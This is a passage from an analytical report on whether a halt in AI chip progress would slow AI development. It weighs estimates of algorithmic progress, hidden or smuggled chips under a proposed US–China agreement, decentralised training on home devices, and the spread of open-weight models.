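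Hard drive prices offer some evidence that a loss of production can set back progress even after factories recover. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region with about a quarter of the world's capacity to make hard drives. Gwern had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51 that March. On the previous trend, a 3-terabyte drive should have cost about $50 a year later, but it cost $200. Production volumes recovered by September 2012, yet a 3-terabyte drive still cost $130 in August 2013, and prices never returned to their old trend. The floods may not explain all of this, since mergers also reduced the industry to three manufacturers.

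Closing whole fabs would badly hurt other users, because smartphone chips come from the same kind of factory. Governments could spare most of those users by closing only the production of high-bandwidth memory, but designers would then look for ways to build AI chips without it. Either way, the first country to restart production would have the only new AI chips in the world, so each government would have a strong incentive to keep some equipment and engineers in reserve.

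## Would better algorithms undo the effect of a plateau?

Better algorithms would eventually undo the effect of a plateau, but nobody knows how fast they will improve well enough to say when. In the earlier example, algorithms get three times as efficient each year. The price of a training run then falls to a thousandth in 4.8 years if chips also improve, and in 6.3 years if they stop improving. Published estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. The gain could shrink if compute stopped growing, because much of the past progress seems to have depended on ever larger training runs. It could also rise if AI takes over the research or someone finds a far cheaper way to build AI.

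### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute older and newer methods need to reach the same performance. If a score that took 10²⁴ FLOP last year takes a quarter of that today, algorithms have become four times as efficient. The word "algorithms" is a bit misleading, because the gain includes better training data.

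Most estimates of algorithmic progress rely on models that companies have already released. The simplest method is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. With only a few models per line, the results can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that this implies a 5¹²-fold efficiency gain per year, or about 244 million-fold. A more elaborate method fits an equation that predicts performance from compute and release date. It uses more of the data, but it wrongly assumes that every company's methods are equally good at any given time.

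A few researchers have instead trained models with old and new methods under the same conditions, so they know what caused any difference in the results. These experiments would be very expensive at full scale, so the models are tiny compared with the leading ones.

### Why the estimates differ so much

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* used 231 models to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, close to the threefold gain in the worked example. With newer data, the interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. A 2025 follow-up estimated a sixfold gain a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. Genewein and colleagues cite the sixfold figure for modern models.

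Later estimates from released models are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, fits trend lines to the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. In February 2026, Epoch AI published a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Anson Ho, who wrote it, warned that his guess might change from day to day.

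Experiments give much lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, combining publicly known model designs and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. When they compared old and new combinations directly, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated a gain of 2.1-fold a year by extrapolating from small models to larger ones.

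The table puts these rates into the worked example, in which chips would otherwise improve 1.4-fold a year.

| Source | Method | Gain per year | Years to a thousandth of the price, chips frozen | Years added by the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments | 1.57-fold | 15.3 | 6.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Equation fitted to released models | About 3-fold | 6.3 | 1.5 |
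| Epoch AI, 2025 | Equation fitted to released models | 6-fold | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess from all the evidence | 10-fold | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| MIRI | Lines through the cheapest models | 60-fold | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Part of the gap comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. That figure, like most estimates, leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Released models have also gained from post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. The experiments don't cover post-training. Some developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

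The higher estimates are therefore more relevant to a group that wants to copy an existing ability cheaply, as long as it can get output from a model that has it. If governments kept the most powerful models out of reach, such a group would catch up more slowly. Distillation also does little for a developer trying to surpass the best existing model, since there is no better model to learn from.

One well-documented case supports the lower estimates. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat now reaches the same performance for $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, suggests that this 600-fold fall over seven years might combine a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, eightfold from better data, fivefold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from software tuned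 to the chips. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes calls this a quick check by a non-expert, and GPT-2 is very small by today's standards.

Byrnes also points out that people can easily count the same gain as both hardware and algorithmic progress. When a new chip supports shorter numbers, engineers have to adapt the training software before anyone benefits. A company may record the result as algorithmic progress even though it depended on the new chip. Some of the progress attributed to algorithms would therefore stop when chips stopped improving. Tuning software to a fixed chip also has a limit, because a program can't use more than 100% of the chip's speed.

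Running a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of this threefold gain. The gain matters for control because a model with a dangerous ability may need fewer and fewer chips to run, even if nobody trains a larger model.

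### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues replaced modern components of small language models with older ones to find out which inventions had made language models more efficient. At that scale, all the changes they tested together produced a 7.9-fold gain. Including published estimates for changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

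Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more in larger training runs. The more important one is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In the experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The other is a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. All the changes together give an extrapolated gain of 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the trend for notable models in 2023. The switch to Transformers and the 2022 correction account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

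Developers with very little compute gained much less from algorithms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at perhaps 20-fold over a decade, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law. At that rate, if chips stopped improving, a thousandfold fall in price would take 23 years instead of 11.

But a single H100 can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in about ten seconds. The basement cluster in the worked example, with 20 H100s running for 90 days, could perform 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the scale at which the extrapolated gain runs into the thousands. So the finding gives little reassurance about well-equipped small groups, though it may give some about people with only a laptop.

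The finding matters more for forecasting, because a developer can switch from LSTMs to Transformers only once. If it then trains ever larger models with an unchanged design, its advantage over an LSTM keeps growing, by about 63% a year in one of the calculations, but the same models show no progress relative to an ordinary modern Transformer. A forecast of how quickly today's leading systems will get cheaper to copy should start from the methods those systems already use, which excludes part of the historical gain. That would put the yearly gain below threefold, unless new inventions as important as the Transformer appear or data and post-training keep improving quickly.

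The evidence for this is only suggestive. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The study ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared, which Epoch AI credits with a roughly tenfold gain on some tests.

### Does algorithmic progress depend on growing compute?

If the biggest gains appear only at scale, researchers need a lot of compute to find them. A method that looks mediocre in a small test might be a breakthrough in a large one. For example, training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. The reverse also happens. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, has described ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

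*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that models could reach with a given amount of compute in pre-training (the main stage of training, before post-training). On four of six tests, the limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. This suggests that the best scores improved rather little over time without more compute. Mathematical reasoning was the exception, where the best scores at a fixed amount of compute kept rising. Post-training may explain much of that rise, and the study doesn't count the compute used for it.

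*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress. It measures AI ability by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Under its assumption, if compute grows half as fast, the length of those tasks also grows half as fast. This result follows from the assumption, so it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

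The AI Futures Project's model, which produced the earlier forecasts for a stop in compute growth, accounts for both compute and labour. In the model, the automated coder, an AI that can take over the programming at an AI company, arrives in 2039 instead of 2030 if compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, and in March 2031 if it stops growing at the start of 2029.

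The date of the stop matters so much because developers keep the compute they have, so they lose nothing at first and more with each year of missed growth. By 2029, the automated coder is only about 14 months away, which leaves little time for the loss to build up. Either stop would still slow the later progress from automated coding to superintelligence. In the model, that takes 1.3 years by default, four years with the 2029 stop, and well over five with the 2027 stop.

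The results depend on a few judgements, some of them from interviews and surveys of researchers:

- Ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold.
- A hundred times as much programming labour only doubles it.
- Compute for experiments now grows about threefold a year, and human labour about twofold. Both slow down by 2030.

Together these imply that about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from compute. If compute stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually slows to about 30% of its normal rate, averaging perhaps half the normal rate over the first twelve years.

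In the worked example, halving the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress lengthens the wait from 6.3 years to 12.6. In the LessWrong debate, Oliver Habryka guessed that AI progress as a whole would slow to a quarter of its speed without further scaling, which matches the 2027 run. If algorithmic progress alone fell to a quarter of its logarithmic rate, the yearly gain would drop from threefold to 1.3-fold and the wait would grow from 6.3 years to about 25, but the model's figures suggest a wait closer to 12.6 years.

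These runs assume that compute stops growing. A plateau in chip quality would only slow that growth, because companies could keep buying more chips. According to Genewein and colleagues, better chips provide about 30% of the growth in compute, and higher spending provides the rest. Freezing chip quality would therefore remove about a fifth of the growth in research effort (30% of the 70% that comes from compute). If algorithmic progress slowed by the same fraction, the wait would be about 8 years instead of 6.3.

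A hardware plateau would have more effect after spending levels off, because better chips would then be the main source of growth in compute. Stopping chip progress at that point would come close to the condition in the model runs. Spending will probably slow before chips reach their physical limits, so a plateau caused by those limits might slow algorithmic progress considerably. A plateau that governments imposed today would slow it much less.

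### Would scarcity make researchers more efficient?

Researchers who can't count on better chips might work harder on saving compute. To offset the plateau completely, they would have to increase algorithmic gains from threefold to 4.2-fold a year, making up for the 1.4-fold yearly gain that chips no longer provide.

Some signs suggest that researchers can change course in this way. Lu interprets the efficient designs of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi, as responses to the rising cost of scaling. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI also observed in early 2026 that AI models' abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

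However, these cases don't show that algorithms improve faster when compute is scarce, only that developers found another route when one kind of compute stood still. Companies already have a strong reason to save compute, since they can put whatever they save into a better model. With fewer chips, researchers would probably learn more from each experiment, but they would run fewer of them. A lack of compute also kept the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues small, according to Epoch AI, so nobody can yet confirm their conclusion at full scale.

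Scarcity could well recover part of the loss. It seems unlikely to recover all of it, particularly if compute as a whole stopped growing.

### AI that does the research

AI could speed up algorithmic progress even on a fixed number of chips, because the same chips can run more automated researchers as AI becomes more efficient. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) works out the conditions under which this feedback would keep accelerating while compute and the number of human researchers stay constant.

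Two conditions have to hold. AI has to take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough, or the work that only humans can do will slow overall progress. AI also has to become more efficient quickly enough, or the same amount of AI labour from the fixed chips will be spread over more and more tasks. Meanwhile, new ideas get harder to find. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double AI's efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is that it multiplies efficiency by 2.1, just above the threshold.

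Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is the share of simulations in which such an acceleration occurs, given inputs that span the published estimates, and not its probability. In the central estimate, efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

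The calculation covers only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models, which the AI Futures model treats as the main constraint. Including it would make a lasting acceleration on fixed chips less likely. Other limits may apply too. A July 2026 Epoch AI report argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that shortages of training data would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

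The direct evidence so far mostly concerns programming. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. That is a big change in programming output, but it doesn't show how much faster researchers are discovering better algorithms.

Epoch AI's Ho gives roughly a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year if AI automated the research. At that speed, the thousandfold fall in the worked example would take about seven months, and it would hardly matter whether chips were improving.

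### A different kind of AI

All these estimates describe gradual improvements to language models. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a different kind of AI to replace them, one that works more like the human brain and needs far less compute. He thinks a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, with about a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. That one change would equal the whole thousandfold fall in the worked example.

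Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. The cortex consists largely of one repeated structure, which learns everything from language to engineering, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. He concludes that a general and fairly simple learning method exists and that researchers haven't found it yet. Once they do, he thinks tens of thousands of people or groups could train a superintelligence, and going from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. In mid-2025 he guessed that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

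One objection is that someone should have found such a valuable method by now. Researchers have studied the cortex for decades, and their simulations still do nothing useful. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is so much money to be made, but replies that simple ideas can take a long time to find. Suitcases got wheels many years after it became possible to add them, and people were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

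In the February 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes said he no longer used the word "plateau" for language models, and he supposed he would have been surprised by how powerful they had become. He still expected another kind of AI to overtake them.

The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that people are about to work out how to do it, or that the result would run well on a graphics card. Large efficiency jumps have been rare in AI, and the Transformer's advantage was modest until developers scaled it up. Byrnes's scenario therefore looks less likely than continued dependence on large amounts of compute, but it is also the scenario in which a plateau would help least. If researchers can find the new method with toy models, as he expects, a halt in chip progress wouldn't delay the discovery, and the chips people already own would be enough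 to use it.

### Could governments restrict research on algorithms?

A limit on training compute gets weaker every year if algorithms keep improving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 20,000 H100s could complete in 90 days, is 60 times that limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run within the limit would reach the same ability after 3.7 years. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would take less than two years.

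For this reason, Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would also ban research that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, among other methods, because they couldn't count research the way they can count chips.

Research is harder to restrict than hardware for other reasons too. A leaked method lets a secret project get more out of every chip it has, whereas a smuggled chip adds only one. Inspectors would also need to understand the research to judge whether it broke the rules, and the same work might make AI both safer and more capable. Byrnes considers it hopeless to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results online, calling it "a hell of an ask".

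Some kinds of algorithmic progress look easier to restrict. Patel and Han found that better data contributed more than better model design, at least in small models, and leading companies obtain much of their data on an industrial scale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Governments could find contracts of that size much more easily than an idea in someone's notebook. If discovering the best methods requires large experiments, limits on compute would also indirectly restrict research.

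Governments would have to decide whether to let researchers publish. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, companies have less reason to race for discoveries because they have to reveal all their research. The two governments also steer companies towards progress that is hard to copy, such as methods that work only at large scale. But any secret project could use the published methods without doing the research itself.

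Some critics of the plan would rather punish researchers for sharing new methods, as the United States does with some military technology. That might keep an efficient method away from amateurs. But if the American and Chinese governments both knew of one that ran on modest hardware, each could use it without the other noticing, and an agreement based on counting chips would no longer restrain either.

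## Would existing chips and home computers be enough to escape the limits?

A halt in chip progress would leave every existing chip working. A government that hid some chips from inspectors could still run a large AI project, though by the most detailed estimate it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Phones and home computers could hardly train a leading model together, because their connections are too slow. But they can already run models that others have trained and published, and a plateau would do very little to prevent that.

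### How much computing power already exists

Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of them were running if buyers take three months to install a chip, or 12 million if they take six. If that stock of 20 million grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's figure for sales growth, it is now around 50 million. At that pace it would reach 125 million by the end of 2027, somewhat more than the 100 million that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025.

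Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total. Meta owned about 2.3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million and Anthropic to at least a million, while Elon Musk's xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

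Outsiders can locate a large part of this stock without inspection rights. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its public database covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. Finding the rest would require sales records and inspections.

How long the chips will last is less certain. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. If 5% of chips failed each year, about 60% would still work after ten years, compared with about 35% if 10% failed each year and 11% if 20% did.

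Chips may also be usable for longer than owners have kept them in the past. Owners have a reason to scrap working chips when newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space. If chips stopped improving, owners would lose that reason and would probably keep most chips until they broke.

### What a plateau does to hidden chips

If 1.5% of today's chip stock, or 750,000 H100-equivalents, escaped inspection, a hardware plateau would help whoever held those chips keep up. Hidden chips fall behind when everyone else can buy faster ones, but if chips stopped improving, a hidden chip would stay as good as a new one until it wore out.

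How much stopping hardware progress helps depends mainly on whether fabs keep making chips. The table starts from a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, 30 million of them made in the past year, and assumes no chips fail. "Better" means chips improve 1.4-fold a year, as in the worked example. "More" means fabs make 1.8 times as many chips each year as the year before. Together, the two give the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth.

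| Chip production over the next three years | World stock after three years | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|
| More chips, and better ones | 780 million | 0.1% |
| More chips, but no better | 370 million | 0.2% |
| Same number each year, but better | 230 million | 0.3% |
| Same number each year, and no better | 140 million | 0.5% |
| No new chips at all | 50 million | 1.5% |

If chip quality stops improving, the hidden share after three years is roughly double what it would be otherwise. It still falls well below its initial 1.5%, because the open stock keeps growing. Hidden chips keep their full relative worth only if production stops too, so a secret stock matters most when the fabs are closed, which is the most drastic way to limit compute.

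The hidden share of chips matters if safety depends on open projects staying ahead of secret ones. But if a danger arises once AI reaches a fixed level of ability, what anyone else owns is irrelevant. 750,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, around a hundred times the size of GPT-4's, whether or not chips elsewhere improve.

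Wear would do little to solve this problem. If a tenth of the hidden chips broke each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, the remaining chips could do 2.7 times as much as the year before. Two thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel out the better algorithms. The owners would have to invent those algorithms or read about them.

### How far could a secret project get?

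*AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project that contains Plan A, is the fullest attempt to answer this question. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, even though the group assumes China cheats as much as it can.

In the branch with a secret Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is one four-hundredth of the world's total at the start of 2029, which is about 200 million, with roughly half in use for AI research and development. It is still more than the roughly 400,000 that OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Even so, *Introducing Plan A* reports that it would take "somewhere north of a decade" for the project's AI to improve itself enough to give China a decisive strategic advantage.

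The number of undetected chips could be higher than 500,000. If inspectors found 98.5% of the 200 million chips, they would miss 3 million, six times as many. The group's 80% interval for what China could divert is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, assuming it started a year before the deal and left no unambiguous evidence. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million chips, with a median of 1.5 million before allowing for the chance that inspectors later find the project.

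One reader of the scenario worked out that the secret project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it needed more than ten years to do what companies would otherwise have done in about one. A co-author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it.

"More than a decade" looks plausible but a little optimistic under the assumptions in the AI Futures Project's timelines model. The secret project has 200 times less compute than all the AI developers working openly put together, which in the model would make its research about eight times slower. If it also had a hundred times less programming labour, it would be sixteen times slower. A year of the industry's work would therefore take the project eight to sixteen years. But the right comparison might be with one leading company, and the project would be only four to nine times slower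 than a company with a fifth of the industry's compute.

The estimate also depends on when the deal starts, which in the scenario is about a year before AI can take over the programming at an AI company. The group says secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal came later, when the hidden chips could already run capable automated researchers. It also expects better verification tools, including reliable lie detectors, to make the two governments very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. If those tools don't arrive, a secret project would have longer to work.

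The biggest disagreement is about algorithms, because the secret project can use research that companies publish under Plan A. Plan A is meant to limit this by getting most progress from larger training runs. One critic objected that a human brain may need only about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what one H100 provides, so 1.5 million H100-equivalents could in principle run about 10,000 human-level minds at a hundred times human speed. That would require the kind of brain-like learning method that Byrnes expects, which nobody has found yet.

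A halt in chip production would weaken the estimate too. One of the group said that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain one if governments had dismantled the chip industry instead. In that case, by 2040 the project might have made its algorithms ten to a hundred times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else was still negotiating how to restart. He didn't think the outcome was obvious.

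### Smuggled chips as a test of the 98.5%

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can evade legal limits. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of AI compute in China. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

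The median is 3.3% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, more than twice the share that Plan A's inspectors would miss. But this comparison makes the plan look worse than it should, because the two countries had no agreement when the smuggling took place and nobody was inspecting Chinese data centres. Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden, either, and many may be in large, visible buildings.

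Chips that have already been smuggled also matter less as the total stock grows. If all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents stayed hidden, they would make up 1.3% of today's stock of about 50 million, but only 0.3% of the 200 million that the scenario assumes for 2029. If production stopped early, their share would stay near 1.3%.

### The chips that nobody hides

A government doesn't need secret chips if it can use the ones it has already declared. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has commented on Plan A, objects that the plan adds "dry tinder". Monitored data centres would fill up with chips that the rules bar from dangerous research, and their owners could quickly switch them to that research if the agreement collapsed. In the scenario's figures, the declared stock is 400 times as large as the secret project's.

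A plateau in chip quality wouldn't remove this risk, because the declared chips would also keep their value. A cap on the number of chips would reduce it. Partly for this reason, and partly because it would be easier to enforce, the AI Futures Project has said that a version of Plan A that limits compute more and algorithms less would be worth working out. But while a larger declared stock makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, it also makes any hidden stock less important as long as the agreement lasts.

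Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72% is in the United States and 10% is in China, so the United States would start well ahead in a collapse. China might catch up if chips were still improving and it were building good ones. In a plateau, it could catch up only by making or buying more chips of the same quality.

### Could phones and home computers train a leading model?

Ordinary devices are much harder to count than AI chips, but they are badly suited to training. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. There are several billion of these devices, so training would require hundreds of millions of them. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, but not secretly.

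Memory and connection speed are bigger obstacles to training on home devices than computing power. During training, the devices have to keep exchanging their adjustments to the model's parameters. The largest open-weight models have one terabyte of parameters, which would take 22 hours to send once over a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory can't hold even a hundredth of them. Engineers can reduce the traffic by exchanging data less often or compressing it, but a data centre doesn't have to make these compromises.

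The largest successful training run spread over many locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier run, according to Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, and it used AI chips, not phones. AI chips are scarce and expensive, and many people would like to do without them, so Alexander takes this as evidence that the method is uneconomic. That inference is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about the future, because almost anyone who wants to train a model today can rent time in a data centre. If governments closed off that option, more people would work on the alternatives.

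Better algorithms would also let smaller runs match today's leading models. A decentralised run of the present size, at 0.1% of frontier scale, is a thousand times too small, the same gap as in the worked example. If algorithms get three times as efficient each year, such a run could match today's leading models after 6.3 years without getting any larger. The share of phones and computers needed to match them would fall from 5–10% to about 0.2–0.4% after three years and 0.02–0.04% after five, or perhaps one or two million devices.

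A plateau in consumer chips would do little to delay the point at which home computers are enough to escape the limits. At current growth rates, the total computing power of consumer devices will not double until the mid-2030s. Algorithms improve threefold a year, which has the same effect as that doubling in less than eight months. However, the AI Futures Project worries that advanced AI could cause an economic boom in which factories make far more consumer hardware. A limit on consumer chips would then matter more.

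Training a leading-edge model on home computers is not realistic now and probably won't become so, because the leaders' training runs keep growing too. It is more realistic to use home computers to reach a fixed level of ability some years after the leaders do.

### Running a model at home

Running a finished model is far easier than training one. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 (around $2,500), with the best models of any kind. The home models were six to seven and a half months behind on three measures of knowledge and reasoning, and about a year behind in a ranking based on users' preferences.

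The real gap is probably somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Epoch AI also assumed fairly short conversations. A model that reasons at length needs more of the card's memory for its working notes, which would reduce the largest model that fits from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

Someone with more than one card can get closer to the frontier. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Holding a one-terabyte model in memory would take 32 RTX 5090s, at a total cost of about $80,000, which many small businesses could afford.

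Epoch AI names several causes of this trend, including better small models and better cards, but doesn't say how much each contributes. Its data allow a rough estimate, by comparing the best models that the RTX 5090 and the previous card, the RTX 4090, could each hold in August 2025. The 4090 could hold a model of up to about 28 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion for the 5090. The starting point is Google's Gemma 2 27B, the best model that fitted on the 4090 in June 2024.

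| Measure | Gemma 2 27B, June 2024 | Best for the older card, August 2025 | Best for the newer card, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 36% | 69% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 57% | 77% | 82% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 20 | 49 | 53 |

The newer card accounts for between an eighth and a fifth of the improvement, and better models of roughly the same size or smaller account for the rest. If Nvidia had never released a card with more memory than the 4090, home users would have been about two months behind. This estimate covers only one change of card and considers memory but not speed, so users with an old card might also wait longer for answers. A ten-year plateau would put them further behind.

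A plateau's indirect effect would probably be larger. Small models improve partly through distillation from large ones, so if the lack of better chips slowed progress at the frontier, there would be less to distill. Small models would still catch up with the abilities that large models already had, up to the unknown limit of what 40 billion parameters can hold.

How dangerous this is depends on how many copies someone needs. One copy might be enough to help an amateur with a biological weapon, but running an automated research laboratory with a million copies still requires a data centre, which inspectors can find.

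### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. The ban was possible because every user had to go through Anthropic or one of its partners.

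The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off access to it after release. Someone who has downloaded the parameters can run the model without an internet connection, so the developer doesn't know who has a copy and can't send an instruction to delete it. Withdrawing the licence makes further use illegal but doesn't stop the program from working. A safeguard added to a later version doesn't affect the earlier one, and owners can retrain their copy to remove any safeguards it came with.

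The files are also small enough to share easily. At about half a byte per parameter, the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 takes up about 22 gigabytes. It can be downloaded over a 100-megabit connection in half an hour or stored on a cheap memory stick. The slow connections that keep home computers from training a model together do little to prevent sharing, because each user needs to download the model only once.

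The AI Futures Project's Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but it would not try to track down existing ones. If new releases stopped and graphics cards stopped improving, home users would be left with the best models already in circulation. However, one critic of Plan A points out that if companies have to publish their research, someone may find a technique that makes old open-weight models much more capable, and people could apply it to copies downloaded years before.

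## Would a plateau let more countries make advanced chips?

A plateau would probably allow China to make chips as good as anyone's within about fifteen years, but few other countries would follow. Only a handful of companies make the best chips, partly because the best process keeps changing. By the time a follower masters one, the leaders have moved to the next. If the leaders stopped advancing, a follower could keep working on the same process until it caught up. A limit on advanced chips would then need the consent of the follower's government.

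A plateau wouldn't help followers make chips of today's quality much sooner. A country four years behind will reach that level in about four years whether or not the leaders stop, though it might move faster if a new fab could no longer become outdated. The main change is that the leaders lose their advantage. This matters most where control depends on one side's lead, or on only a few governments having the best chips.

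### How many companies reached each node

*Slowing Moore's Law* takes its count of 20 manufacturers at 130 nm and five at 22 and 20 nm from a July 2012 slide. By then 130 nm was about ten years old, while 22 nm chips had only just gone on sale. The older node may have had more manufacturers partly because companies had more time to catch up to it.

The 28 nm node shows how quickly other manufacturers can catch up with the first. TSMC was the first to make 28 nm chips in volume. Shortly before 14 nm chips appeared, SemiWiki listed six companies offering 28 nm and expected prices to fall considerably as they competed.

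| Node | Companies making it | Age of the node at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 20 | About 10 years |
| 28 nm | 1 (TSMC) | New |
| 28 nm | 6 (TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC, IBM) | About 3 years |
| 22 and 20 nm | 5 | New |
| 7 nm | 2 (TSMC, Samsung) | New |
| 7 nm | 4 (TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC) | About 8 years |
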